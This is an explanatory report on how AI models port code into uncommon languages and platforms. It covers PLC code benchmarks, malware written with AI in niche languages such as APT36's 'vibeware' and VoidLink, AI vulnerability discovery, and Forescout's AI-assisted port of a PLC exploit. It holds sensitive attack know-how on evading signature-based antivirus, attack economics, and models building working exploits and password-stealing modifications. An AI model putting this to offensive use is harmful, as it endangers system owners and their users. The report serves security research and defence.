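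IBM sells an AI product that translates COBOL into Java. *Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation* (2025) describes how its developers check the translations. No general procedure can determine whether any two programs always behave alike, and the large differences between COBOL and Java make the comparison harder. Some methods of checking also need experts in COBOL-to-Java translation. IBM therefore built an automated system that evaluates translations at scale and finds problems such as COBOL statements that often turn into invalid Java.

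A bank can check a translation of its own code by running the old and new programs on the same transactions and looking for differences. An outsider without the bank's code, data or mainframe has no original to translate and nothing to compare the result with.

The French AI company Mistral had a similar advantage when it moved an engineering program from Fortran, another old language, to C++. The original ran without any external system, so Mistral could compare the new code's behaviour with it. The first stage covered 40,000 of 300,000 lines. A reservoir engineer reviewed the design of each module, and people also checked the finished code. Mistral warns that a port would be harder if the old program no longer ran or if it contained physics that nobody had written down.

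### Code for industrial controllers

A PLC repeats a short cycle, called a scan, in which it reads its inputs, runs its program and updates its outputs. The international standard IEC 61131-3 defines the usual PLC languages, including Structured Text, which resembles the older language Pascal, and ladder diagrams, which look like electrical wiring plans.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 301 Structured Text tasks in *Compilation Is Not Correctness*. Each task had instructions reviewed by two PLC engineers and a correct reference program that the models could not see. The researchers ran the AI's program and the reference on the same inputs, compared every output after every scan, and counted a single difference as failure.

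Of the programs GPT-5.5 wrote, 96.7% compiled and 84.4% behaved correctly. The averages for all eight models were 84.9% and 74.6%. Half of the reference programs had 29 lines or fewer. The models succeeded on 87.2% of tasks whose reference program had up to 20 lines, but on only 48.6% of those with more than 80.

One program by the older model GPT-4o was supposed to shift four stored bits by one position, but it copied the new bit into all four. The outputs were wrong for two scans until a reset corrected them, so a check of only the last scan would have passed the program. The same check would have missed 98 of the 157 programs that ran but behaved wrongly. A brief error on a display may go unnoticed, but an error in an output that controls a motor might start it at the wrong moment.

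The most common faults were outputs that changed wrongly or at the wrong point (43 of the 157), followed by arithmetic and boundary errors (35) and mistakes in timing or the order of steps (25). In one kind of timing mistake, the program runs a timer before giving it the current inputs, so the timer works with values from the previous scan. Such code compiles because it breaks no rule of the language.

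Earlier studies checked AI-written PLC code with a mix of compilers, test runs and formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program has a certain property, such as never opening two valves together. Such a proof covers only properties that somebody thought to write down. Chen and colleagues point out that the success rates in these studies are hard to compare because the tasks and standards differed. *Converting IEC 61131-3 LD into SFC Using Large Language Model* (2025), which covers translating ladder diagrams into another PLC language, criticises an earlier study for using standard metrics without a manual check.

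Chen and colleagues also tried a version of the repair loop. The model wrote five programs for each task, got one chance to fix compiler errors in each, and chose among them using tests it had written itself. The average success rate rose from 74.6% to 83.3%, but GPT-5.5 gained only about two percentage points. That is far less than GPT-5 gained in Idris, where it could try up to 20 times against tests that people had written. A model that misunderstands a task can make the same mistake in both the program and the test.

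Ladder diagrams have received less scrutiny than Structured Text. *A Benchmark Suite and Ground-Truth Methodology for Formal Verification of IEC 61131-3* (2026) provides 50 verification tasks, half of them with graphical ladder diagrams, and states that no earlier formal-verification suite had covered such diagrams. It uses the graphical form because engineers exchange programs that way.

All the Structured Text results come from simulation. Chen and colleagues used a free compiler and a simulated clock, and note that the timing of a physical controller would have to be measured separately. A correct program for a 29-line task also doesn't show that a model understands the plant the controller runs.

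### Where translation breaks

Even Bun's million checks missed some problems. The port introduced 19 known faults, all since repaired, and most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a line both checked a condition and updated a list. Zig always runs such a line, but Rust runs it only in the test version and removes it from the version users receive, where the list stopped updating. Li and colleagues found a similar problem with text-search patterns, which follow slightly different rules in Go and Rust and sometimes failed without an error message.

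Source code may not describe everything the hardware does. Vladimir Varankin wanted to run FreeBSD on a 2016 MacBook Pro, but FreeBSD had no driver for the laptop's Wi-Fi chip. He described his attempt to build one in a FreeBSD mailing list post, *Rebuilding brcmfmac Wi-Fi driver with the help of AI* (2026). Linux had a driver, but the blogger sk reports in *How AI Helped One Developer Build a MacBook WiFi Driver for FreeBSD* that a direct AI port of it failed. Varankin then had one AI write an 11-chapter specification, used others to check it, and gave it to a separate agent that built a new driver from scratch. The driver connects to ordinary password-protected networks but is still experimental.

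AI thus supplied the missing documentation, but it had a working Linux driver to learn from, and Varankin had the laptop to test on. An old industrial device may have no public driver or emulator. Failed tests can also do more harm than the restart a crashed Wi-Fi driver requires, because a faulty controller program can damage the equipment.

### Whether scarce training data still protects a language

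The argument that obscurity still protects niche platforms rests mainly on how models perform without tools. GPT-5's unaided score fell steadily from Python to Erlang to Idris, each of which has less public code than the one before. Weaker models such as Kimi K2.5 did badly in strange languages even with unlimited test runs.

For a language with a free compiler and a clear specification, however, this protection looks weak. GPT-5 solved 54 of the 56 Idris exercises once it could see compiler errors, and GPT-5.4 solved nearly everything in languages with almost no public code. Similarity to a common language may also help, which could explain why GPT-5.5 got most of the short programs in Structured Text, a specialised language, right at the first attempt. AI now seems able to port code even when data is scarce, but with a stronger model and more attempts.

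There is much less evidence for large programs in rare languages. The Idris, Brainfuck and PLC tasks are small. The 21 programs in RepoMod-Bench involve only common languages, and the big ports were all into a common language, even when they started from a less common one. Someone porting a program to a niche platform has to translate in the opposite direction. The FreeBSD driver comes closest to this, and it only partly succeeded. Still, a port that would fail most of these tests can satisfy someone who needs only one function of the program.

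Bun's port cost about 31 cents per original line. At that rate, porting a 5,000-line program would cost about $1,500, far less than the $50,000 fixed cost in the earlier break-even example. But the port's $165,000 cost leaves out Sumner's pay and the years of work that went into Bun's tests. On a platform without tests or an emulator, building them could easily cost more than the translation.

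## Malware written in uncommon languages

By 2026, security companies had caught attackers using AI to produce malware in languages that few programmers know. These cases are evidence that porting code now takes little effort for attackers as well as for legitimate developers. They don't show that niche platforms have become easier to attack, because the malware targeted ordinary office computers and servers.

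### Why an unfamiliar language hides a program

Antivirus software usually examines a file before it runs, a method called static analysis. The check needs to be fast, because about 280,000 malware samples appeared each day in 2024. The software often looks for a signature, a pattern that analysts have found in earlier malware. Rewriting the malware in another language can remove the pattern, because compilers differ in how they arrange instructions and store text. Some languages also add a lot of supporting code, for instance to manage memory, which makes the harmful part harder to find.

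Apostolopoulos, Koutsokostas and colleagues (2025) tested how well antivirus software detects malware written in uncommon languages in *Coding Malware in Fancy Programming Languages for Fun and Profit*. They wrote two simple, well-known malicious programs in 39 languages, using 50 compilers or packaging tools, and made no other attempt to hide them. They submitted the resulting files to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with about 70 antivirus engines. On average, about 6% of the engines flagged the first program and 21.7% flagged the second. Versions that did the same thing had from 6 to 81,793 functions, the blocks of code that make up a program.

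Language explains only part of these low detection rates, since versions in common languages also got past many engines. Using a different compiler for the same language sometimes made a large difference. The test covered only static analysis, whereas a full security product would also monitor the program as it ran.

Apostolopoulos and colleagues also looked up the VirusTotal results for 399,043 real malicious Windows programs. Detection rates varied with the language and compiler, especially among the less-used ones, and the differences remained in later scans. This correlation doesn't establish causation, because attackers who choose unusual languages may also be better at hiding in other ways.

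Unfamiliar code also slows down the people who study malware. They often have to reverse engineer a program, working out what it does from its machine instructions alone. Most of their tools and experience are suited to C and similar languages. In 2012, researchers at the security company Kaspersky could not identify the language behind part of Duqu, a spying program, and asked other programmers for help. They concluded it was most likely C, one of the most common languages, written in an unusual style.

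### Uncommon languages before AI

Attackers used unusual languages long before AI models could write them. A virus called Grip contained an interpreter for Brainfuck, one of the deliberately strange languages that researchers later used to test AI agents. The hacking group APT28 first wrote the downloader for its Zebrocy malware in Delphi, then rewrote it in Nim in 2019. The group kept the same methods of breaking in, so it apparently found changing the language easier than changing its methods.

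BlackBerry's *Old Dogs New Tricks* (2021) examined malware in Go, D, Nim and Rust after the company's detection systems had detected more of it. According to the full report, as quoted by IT World Canada, such programs made up a small percentage of all malware, but security products usually detected them less often than programs that used the same techniques in a common language. The security company Intezer had counted a rise of nearly 2,000% in Go malware since 2017, according to The Hacker News (2021). The starting number was probably small.

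Many attackers wrote only a loader, a small program that unpacks and starts other malware, in an uncommon language and left the main malware unchanged. SecureWorld (2021) reported that BlackBerry saw a growing number of these loaders. A loader can be short, so porting one took modest effort even for a human programmer.

Attackers also had reasons other than hiding to use Go and Rust. Go programs are easy to compile for several operating systems. Rust prevents many memory errors, which suits ransomware writers because a mistake that leaks the encryption key lets victims recover their files without paying. The growth of malware in these two languages therefore overstates how much attackers valued obscurity.

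By 2023, researchers had also seen a group called Tomiris try malware written in one language after another on the same computer until one version ran. This approach did not originate with AI, though AI has made it easier.

### APT36 and "vibeware"

The most detailed account of AI-assisted malware in rare languages is *APT36*, a study by Schipor, Vrabie and colleagues that the security company Bitdefender published in March 2026. It describes a collection of malware from APT36, a Pakistan-based group also known as Transparent Tribe. The researchers call this malware "vibeware", after "vibe coding", which means letting an AI model write a program with little human checking.

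Schipor and colleagues attributed the campaign to APT36 with medium confidence. The attackers used a mix of tools typical of the group, including one program known from its earlier campaigns. The main victims were the Indian government and its embassies, and the attackers looked especially for documents on army personnel, diplomacy and defence. They also attacked the Afghan government and some private businesses.

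The malware included programs in the niche languages Nim, Zig and Crystal, and in the better-known Rust, Go and C#. Most of the identified victims had several of these programs on their systems at once. The programs often used different languages and communicated in different ways, so if defenders blocked one, the attackers could still get in through another. Schipor and colleagues called this a "Distributed Denial of Detection".

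They also reported that the group produced new variants daily. But a variant may differ only slightly from the one before, and the study lists only 14 tools, some of them old or borrowed.

Schipor and colleagues considered the evidence of AI use conclusive. They found traces of AI-assisted code editors in the project files and emojis in the programs' messages. The editor traces are the stronger evidence, since people also use emojis, but neither shows how much of the code AI wrote.

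The study claims that, with AI, attackers no longer need much expertise to port malware to an unfamiliar language. Porting used to take considerable time and effort, but now an attacker who understands basic program logic can have a model do the translation. The study's best evidence is a pair of backdoors, programs that give an intruder continuing access to a computer. The first was written in Crystal, and most of its samples dated from December 2025 and January 2026. The second, written in Zig, followed on 9 February with nearly identical commands and looked like a direct port.

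Nobody recorded how long APT36's port took or how long it would have taken without AI, so the case does not show how much time AI saved. Tests of legitimate code translation are consistent with the claim that AI makes porting faster. APT36 also had a working loader in Crystal before this campaign, so AI did not give the group its first access to niche languages.

Much of the new malware worked poorly. One program stole passwords from browsers but could not send them anywhere because its developers had left a placeholder in place of the server's address. The Crystal backdoor had a command to check when an infected computer had last been active, but running the check reset the time, so the computer always appeared to be online. It was also meant to keep a central list of infected machines, but had no way to collect the information. Schipor and colleagues found that components began to fail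 once their logic became moderately complex. Similarly, the AI translations of large programs compiled but failed most of their tests.

The code was also derivative. For example, all the tools for getting around one browser protection came from a researcher's public project. The group did not trust its new malware enough to rely on it, so it kept two established attack toolkits, Cobalt Strike and Havoc, in reserve. People still carried out the intrusions by hand and often mistyped commands.

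Schipor and colleagues concluded that vibeware was a "technical regression" for the group, though they warned against underestimating it. Computer Weekly, in *APT36 unleashes AI-generated 'vibeware' to flood targets*, judged the strategy effective despite the errors, because many variants raise the chance that one gets through. The two views are compatible, since a backdoor with a useless status check still lets a spy in. The attackers used the Crystal and Zig backdoors in real intrusions, from first exploring a computer to stealing its files.

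APT36 was still active in August and September 2026. Its new tools included a Rust backdoor and a Rust program that spread through USB drives, according to The Hacker News' *Transparent Tribe Deploys New Rust Backdoor Using Private GitHub Repositories for C2* (2026). The operators sent commands only on weekdays between 4 and 11 a.m. UTC (9 a.m. to 4 p.m. in Pakistan), which suggests that people were doing the work during office hours rather than an automated system.

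### VoidLink and the role of the developer's skill

VoidLink, a malware framework for Linux cloud servers with a core written in Zig, was of much higher quality. Check Point Research's *Unveiling VoidLink* (13 January 2026) attributed it to developers highly skilled in several programming languages and called it far more advanced than typical Linux malware. Check Point had seen no infections by then.

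A week later, Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) gave a very different account of VoidLink's origin. The developer had accidentally exposed source code and planning documents, and the company concluded from them that AI had written almost the entire framework, probably under one person's direction. The plans described months of work by three teams, using Zig, C and Go. But the earliest plans dated from 27 November 2025, and by 4 December VoidLink already worked and had more than 88,000 lines of code.

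The whole project probably took longer than a week. The developer gave the AI a small existing codebase to start from. Cisco Talos, the network company's security research group, later found victims dating back to September and believed the leaked plans were for a second version. It put the reported development time at around two months, which it thought a small team would have struggled to match without AI. Talos could not rule out that the intrusions were authorised security exercises. The attackers did not appear to use AI in the intrusions themselves.

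Even at two months, VoidLink helps to fill a gap in the evidence from legitimate software, where the largest AI translations were all into common languages. An AI produced a large working program whose central part was in Zig, an uncommon language. But it is unclear how many of the 88,000 lines were Zig, and VoidLink was mostly new code rather than a port.

Check Point attributes VoidLink's quality to a capable developer, which is consistent with the port of Bun, where an expert was also in charge. APT36 used AI to produce many programs with little checking, while VoidLink's developer used it to build one program carefully, so the difference in quality is weak evidence about the limits of the AI models.

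A later Bitdefender study supports this reading. *China's 'SilkParasite' espionage operation targeting Central Asia with AI-assisted malware* (Greig, 2026) describes a campaign that used seven malware families, five of them previously unknown. Bitdefender concluded that skilled people had done the engineering and used AI to work faster. The code contained a few signs of AI use, such as placeholders, but not the drop in quality that Bitdefender had found in APT36's malware.

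Careful developers are also less likely to leave such signs. Check Point first took the VoidLink framework for the work of human experts, and learned of AI's role only because of the leak. Known cases of AI-written malware therefore probably overrepresent careless attackers and make its typical quality look worse than it is.

### What cheaper rewriting changes for attackers

An attacker who rewrites malware to hide it can keep targeting a large platform. Suppose, as in the earlier break-even calculation, that each success brings in $400, and that rewriting the malware in an unfamiliar language raises its success rate on Windows from 5% to 6%. With 100,000 reachable victims, the attacker gains an extra $400,000, so even a $50,000 rewrite is well worth it. With 5,000 victims, the gain is only $20,000, so the rewrite is profitable only if it costs less than that.

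In this example, large criminal groups could afford to change languages before AI, which fits the history. Cheap AI porting matters more to small groups. Attackers of any size could also routinely rewrite their malware whenever security companies learn to recognise the last version, because each rewrite would cost $500 instead of $50,000.

AI reduces only the programming work. An attack on a niche target has other requirements, which APT36 and VoidLink's developer avoided by attacking common systems.

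### Why detection by behaviour survives a change of language

A program in any language has to ask the operating system to open a file, start another program or send data over the network. Behavioural detection monitors these requests, so an unknown program that reads thousands of documents and uploads them is as suspicious in Crystal as in C++. Schipor and colleagues found that telltale actions, such as interfering with another program's memory, remained consistent across APT36's tools whatever language they were written in.

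Behavioural detection also works against new malware written in common languages. SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) described a June intrusion in which the attacker used an AI-written script to list the users and computers on a company's network. The script was in PowerShell, which is common on Windows, but signature-based antivirus software had nothing to match it against because it was a one-off. The rest of the intrusion followed a familiar pattern, starting with a login using stolen credentials. If AI can write a new program for every attack, attackers have less need of rare languages to avoid signatures, and behavioural detection becomes more important.

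A change of language can still weaken some behavioural rules. Schipor and colleagues note that many security products have no established behavioural patterns for Crystal and Zig. Some rules are tuned to how common languages manage memory or call the operating system, which an unfamiliar language may do differently. Rules about what the program does to files, other programs and the network should be affected less.

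Attackers can also disguise their malware's behaviour. APT36 and the SilkParasite group both passed data through ordinary cloud services, where it looked like normal office traffic, and VoidLink worked more slowly when it detected security software. These methods work in any programming language. Behavioural detection also requires something to monitor the machine, and many old industrial devices cannot run security software.

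## Flaws in software that few people study

Ported attack code often needs a flaw on the new platform to work. Until recently, finding one took an expert, and most experts studied browsers, phones and the major operating systems. By 2026, AI models were finding serious flaws, some of them decades old, in software that experts had neglected. So far there is evidence that attackers have used only a small share of these flaws.

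### Why experts left small products alone

Ptacek (2026) argues in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* that software has owed its safety partly to good engineering and partly to a "scarcity of elite attention". Ptacek, who found and exploited vulnerabilities professionally for 15 years, recalls top specialists learning exactly how programs store fonts in memory. Fonts were dull, but this knowledge helped them break into browsers, which are valuable and prestigious targets. Hardly anyone made that effort for a printer. Parts of many unglamorous products had never even been tested with a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes.

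Law-abiding researchers had similar reasons to avoid software with few users, as Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) explain in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*. Such software is no easier to understand for having fewer users, but the reward for studying it is smaller. Large projects may pay tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars for a report of a serious vulnerability. Small projects pay nothing, bring little recognition and rarely have anyone responsible for receiving reports.

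### Many easy flaws instead of one hard one

Carlini and colleagues argued in May 2025 that AI would change what was worth attacking. A model could look for thousands of easily found flaws in products with thousands of users each, whereas human attackers had looked for one well-hidden flaw in a product with millions. Easily found flaws should be plentiful in the smaller products because looking for them had never been profitable. The argument uses the same break-even logic as the threshold for small platforms, with AI lowering the fixed cost.

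An attacker also doesn't need a very reliable model. If 10% of attempts fail because the model reported a flaw that doesn't exist, the attacker loses only about 10% of the income.

Carlini and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet look for vulnerabilities in 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. The model flagged 54 extensions. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed 19 vulnerabilities, three of high severity and 16 of medium severity. Running the model cost $270, or $1.35 per extension and $90 per high-severity flaw.

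Carlini and colleagues judged that finding flaws this way was still too expensive for criminals. Companies with millions of users paid an average reward of $501 for a flaw of this type, and one in a tiny extension would be worth far less. Checking the AI's reports would probably cost more than running the AI. If an expert charged $100 an hour and spent an hour on each of the 54 reports, the total would be $5,400, twenty times the AI bill. Carlini and colleagues also asked the model to prove its findings by building working exploits, but it could not yet do so.

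The sample favoured the model, because browser extensions are small programs that developers distribute in JavaScript, a very common language that anyone can read. A controller's built-in software would be much harder to examine. Carlini and colleagues called the analysis preliminary. After they reported the flaws, one developer replied and fixed the problem, and none of the others answered. One vulnerable extension still relied on a web address that its developer had let expire.

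Other experiments in the paper test what an attacker can do after getting in. In one, the researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet control of five test servers running different web programs, written in four languages, and told it to change each program to record users' passwords. The same instruction worked on all five at the first attempt, except that the model failed to restart one of them. A conventional attack tool would have needed a separate version for each program, so the experiment was a small test of porting.

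AI also worked better than ordinary software in less common human languages. The researchers translated emails, half of which contained passwords, from English into ten other languages. Ordinary software for finding sensitive data found less than a tenth as many passwords in Arabic, Bengali or Mandarin as in English, while the AI's results varied by no more than 6% between languages.

In another test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet read the emails of 150 employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company, and correctly identified one who was having an affair. Running this search on all the emails would have cost several thousand dollars. An attacker who can find blackmail material automatically might earn more from each victim, which makes products with few users more attractive targets.

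All these models were at least 18 months old by December 2026. If prices fell 13-fold a year, as Roodman and Bye estimated, a scan that cost $270 in May 2025 would have cost about $21 a year later. Carlini and colleagues also wrote that models were not yet good at finding unknown flaws in popular software, but that claim was out of date within a year.

### Ptacek's forecast and his colleagues' doubts

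Ptacek expects attackers to stop choosing their targets and "just aim at everything", including databases, routers and printers. Regional banks and hospitals everywhere run such equipment, and updating it can mean sending someone to press a button on the device. Criminals could already use it for extortion, but a reliable browser exploit was worth more, so the best specialists ignored it. According to Ptacek, every company's security planning in North America has relied on their lack of interest.

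His main evidence was Anthropic's work with Claude Opus 4.6, which had found 500 high-severity vulnerabilities that people then confirmed. He also spent a week discussing the forecast with experienced vulnerability researchers, and none disagreed about the direction of change. One thought that layered defences would keep exploits difficult to build even when flaws became easy to find. Another expected AI to reproduce published techniques, but pointed out that specialists have never written down many of their own.

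These doubts are more reassuring for browsers than for niche products. Old devices often lack layered defences, and published techniques are probably enough to exploit software that nobody has tested. Ptacek says his most damaging discoveries tended to be boring.

### What AI found in one neglected project

Lalit Maganti maintains the trace processor, a part of Google's Perfetto project that reads recordings of a computer's activity. Hundreds of other tools include it, but it usually handles recordings that users made themselves, so Google put its security effort into the parts of Perfetto that run on live systems. Fuzzers had found the easy flaws, and nobody had time to look for the rest.

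In April 2026, a central team at Google began sending Maganti reports of flaws that AI had found. He described the experience in *Security analysis is finally reaching software's long tail* (first titled *17 bugs in 10 weeks from AI security scanning*). Of the 21 reports, 17 described real flaws, mostly mistakes in handling memory, that had accumulated over nine years of development. Maganti believes almost none of them would have been found a year earlier.

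Of the reports, 81% were of real problems, compared with 35% for the Chrome extensions. The model was probably newer, and Maganti also suspects that someone at Google removed the obvious mistakes before he saw the reports.

All 17 flaws now have fixes. For the simple ones, an AI agent wrote a fix of 10 to 20 lines in about ten minutes, and Maganti checked every line. Others exposed faults in the design and took longer to fix. He expects the reports to run out, since the project has a limited number of files and the AI finds old flaws faster than his team adds new ones.

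This is a favourable case, as Maganti acknowledges. He is paid to maintain the software, and another team searches it for flaws. Most open-source projects have neither advantage, and most makers of the Chrome extensions did not answer their email.

### Old flaws in OpenBSD and FreeBSD

OpenBSD and FreeBSD are free operating systems with few users. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes what an Anthropic model found in each.

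| System | What the model found | Age of the flaw | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD | A flaw that lets an attacker crash a machine over the network | 27 years | Under $20,000 for about 1,000 runs, which also produced several dozen other findings |
| FreeBSD | A flaw that gives a stranger on the internet full control of a server, if it runs a certain file-sharing service | 17 years | Several hours of searching; no price given |

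The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed, so the $20,000 total is the better measure. That works out to a few hundred dollars for each of several dozen findings, though most were less serious.

Both systems now have fixes. OpenBSD is known mainly for its security, so a small user base does not always mean careless code.

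Mythos Preview also wrote a working exploit for the FreeBSD flaw without human help. It found Linux flaws that an attacker could reach over a network, but Linux's layered defences kept it from exploiting any of them remotely, even after several thousand scans. In FreeBSD, the usual protections happened not to cover the faulty code. One example cannot establish a pattern, but this one fits the idea that layered defences protect major systems better than minor ones.

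Finding and exploiting flaws also took less expertise than before. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning.

flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* disputes that the FreeBSD find was a discovery. According to this blog post, FreeBSD's code and a version maintained at MIT had a common origin. MIT corrected its version in 2007, and FreeBSD adopted the uncorrected code a year later. The post claims that the model had seen the correction in training and merely retrieved it. Outsiders cannot check this without the training data. But if it is true, it is hardly good news for niche platforms. Many of them contain old copies of shared code, and a model that remembers a fix from one project could recognise the same mistake wherever it survives.

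Both operating systems publish their source code, which makes flaws easier to find, but they also have active maintainers to fix them. A closed-source accounting package may have no active maintainers. Ptacek thinks no defence now looks weaker than keeping source code closed, because AI can work from the machine instructions. In April 2026, Schneier on Security was unsure whether AI could do this yet but expected that it soon would. Five days later, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had found vulnerabilities in closed-source browsers and operating systems. They gave few details because the makers had not yet fixed the vulnerabilities.

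### How large an advance Mythos Preview was

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence from June, separates finding flaws from building exploits. On about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit building, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. In Anthropic's own tests, Claude Opus 4.6 had turned known Firefox flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

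The gain in finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, high and critical vulnerabilities were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free AI use for such searches, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. The company AISLE says some small, freely available models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic presented. Other AI tools had already checked curl, a widely used program for transferring data, before Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in it and raised four false alarms.

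Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious. Those improvements matter for small products because they reduce the manual checking that probably made up most of the cost in the Chrome experiment. If older or smaller models can find many of the flaws, attackers can search obscure software without access to the most restricted models.

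### Flaws found and flaws used

The security company VulnCheck counted more than 100,000 new entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities between January and mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025. It says that researchers found most of them with the help of AI (Loupia, 2026, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*). *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives a separate count of 97,664, compared with 48,150 for 2025.

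Known use of vulnerabilities by attackers has grown more slowly. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) compares the number of vulnerabilities first seen in use during a period with the number recorded in that period. This ratio fell from 1.9% in the first half of 2025 to 1.4% a year later, and Cornelißen reports that it was still about 1.4% in November. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that attackers had used 14 (1.3%) of 1,061 vulnerabilities found with AI. Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, calls the impact so far "real but modest".

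If the share of vulnerabilities that are exploited holds steady while the total grows, the number exploited also grows. VulnCheck counted 495 newly exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026. If the share stayed at 1.4%, there were about 900 more in the four and a half months from July to mid-November. Greig (2026) reports in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation* that Google's narrower count also rose, from 127 in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026, or about two-thirds more per month.

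Google attributes the rise mostly to attackers quickly exploiting serious flaws, many of them already public, rather than to a surge in newly discovered ones. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said in November 2026 that the AI-assisted attacks it had seen were not novel. Attackers who rely on published flaws especially endanger old equipment that is seldom updated.

More flaws are found than exploited, partly because attackers take time to exploit them. In the first half of 2026, the median delay between a vulnerability's publication and its first known exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025, and some delays last for years. Defenders also found many of the flaws first, although a large number still have not been fixed.

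But attackers may also have had more flaws than they needed. In the first half of 2026, they began using about 200 vulnerabilities within 31 days of publication, close to the 2024 and 2025 figures (196 and 194), although they had far more to choose from. This is consistent with Allodi and colleagues' finding that attackers keep using an old exploit for as long as it works.

On a niche platform, attackers may have had no usable flaw at all, so each new one could make more difference. This would be slow to show up in VulnCheck's data, which counts an attack only if someone notices and reports it. Patchstack and Wordfence, two companies that track flaws in plugins (add-ons) for the website software WordPress, were the first to report 90 of the 495 cases, but few obscure products have anyone watching them so closely.

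Website software accounted for a third of the newly exploited vulnerabilities, many of them in WordPress plugins. Some plugins are small products that few experts have studied, so attackers evidently target little-studied software when it runs on a platform they know. They can use much the same tools on each plugin, whereas an attacker who finds a flaw in an unusual industrial controller still has to learn how to program the device.

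## A test of moving an attack from one industrial controller to another

On 1 September 2026, the security company Forescout published a rare measurement of the time and money needed to port an exploit between industrial devices. Its research group, Vedere Labs, had used Anthropic's Claude to adapt an exploit for one programmable logic controller (PLC) to work on a related one. The final stage took about eight and a half hours and $536 of AI use. But an expert had to keep correcting the AI, and Forescout accepts that the same expert could have done the port faster and more cheaply without it.

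### Two related controllers

The German company WAGO makes both controllers, the 750-852 and the 750-831. Both use networking software called Nucleus, which has a flaw that Vedere Labs itself had discovered. Forescout's *Project Memoria* dates the flaw's announcement to 9 November 2021. A week later, CERT@VDE (2021), a German service that publishes warnings about industrial products, listed both controllers among many WAGO models with the flaw.

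The researchers already had an exploit that let an outsider run code on the 750-852 without a password. It relied on details of that controller's built-in software, so it had to be adapted to work on the 750-831. They gave Claude the exploit, a copy of the 750-831's software and a physical 750-831 for testing.

The conditions were much harder than in most tests of AI code translation. The researchers had no source code for the controller, so Claude had to work from machine instructions. They also had no debugger, a tool that shows what a program is doing as it runs, so they had to judge each failed attempt from how the device behaved. The agents that ported Bun, by contrast, could see exactly which tests had failed.

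### From a crash to a working exploit

The researchers first asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to find the flaw, but it pointed to a different fault, which may be a new vulnerability. In a later session, the model misread the code and produced an exploit that did not work, though its notes helped in the next session. With more guidance, it crashed the 750-831, which confirmed the flaw. Running code on the controller was harder. Attempts failed, and several sessions reached the limit of how much text the model could handle at once before anyone knew why.

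Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model, succeeded, but the researchers changed other things at the same time. The new model could handle five times as much text, and the researchers told it to ask for help when unsure and showed it exactly where the flaw was. It is therefore unclear from the experiment how much of the improvement came from the model itself.

Most of the successful session went into finding one difference in how the two controllers behaved. Within 12 minutes of finding it, Claude had gone from a program that did nothing to two that made the controller send a simple message over the network.

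The researchers then opened a new session and asked for a more ambitious program that would control the PLC remotely. Claude tested increasingly complex versions until one destroyed the device by overwriting part of its permanent memory. The 12-minute figure therefore applies only to very simple programs.

How much such a failure matters depends on the attacker's aim. An extortionist can't charge for restoring a controller that no longer works, but a saboteur may not mind. The crash Sonnet 4.6 caused would be useless to a spy but could still interrupt a plant's operations.

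### What the $536 covers

The bill was $535.74, for a session of 8 hours and 32 minutes spread over several days. It excludes the equipment, the researcher's time, the earlier sessions with Sonnet 4.6 and the later session that destroyed the controller. Forescout gives the eight hours as the time for the final stage only, though Cybersecurity Dive reported it as the total.

The bill also seems too high for the reported usage of 2,600 input tokens and 1.3 million output tokens. In an earlier study, Forescout gave the price of Opus 4.6 as up to $25 per million output tokens, which would make the output cost about $33. The 2,600 input tokens amount to only a few pages, far less than the agent must have read, so the other $500 or so was probably for text that the model read repeatedly. An agent usually resends the earlier part of a session to the model at every step, and AI companies charge for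 this at a reduced rate. If this explanation is right, long sessions full of false leads are expensive even when the finished exploit is short.

If the researcher supervised the whole session and charged $100 an hour, their time would add $853 and bring the total cost to about $1,389. In the earlier break-even example, where each attempt earned $10, the attacker would then need 139 reachable victims instead of 54. The real cost would be higher because it would include the earlier sessions. An attacker without a working exploit to start from would also have to pay for one, which could easily cost more than the port.

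### What the people supplied

Daniel dos Santos, Forescout's vice president of research, told Cybersecurity Dive that the AI helped confirm the flaw on the second controller and build the exploit, but that it "needed the researcher's help to focus on what to exploit and how."

| What the people supplied | Would another attacker have it? |
|---|---|
| A known flaw | Yes, it has been public since 2021 |
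| A working exploit for a related controller | Only after writing or obtaining one |
| The second controller's built-in software | It depends on the manufacturer |
| A physical controller for testing | Only after buying one, and replacing it if a test destroys it |
| Expert judgement and repeated correction | Few would |

Claude still did a substantial part of the work. It located the relevant parts of the controller's software, wrote the test programs and ran them on the device. It also worked out why the exploit kept failing, which Forescout describes as the breakthrough. But by then the researcher had pointed it to the right place and was helping it interpret the machine instructions.

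The researcher's contribution required expertise that few people have, and that scarcity has helped protect industrial equipment. Someone without it might not have noticed that the model was following a false lead, or known what it should try next. The experiment did not include a novice, so it provides no evidence that AI can replace this expertise.

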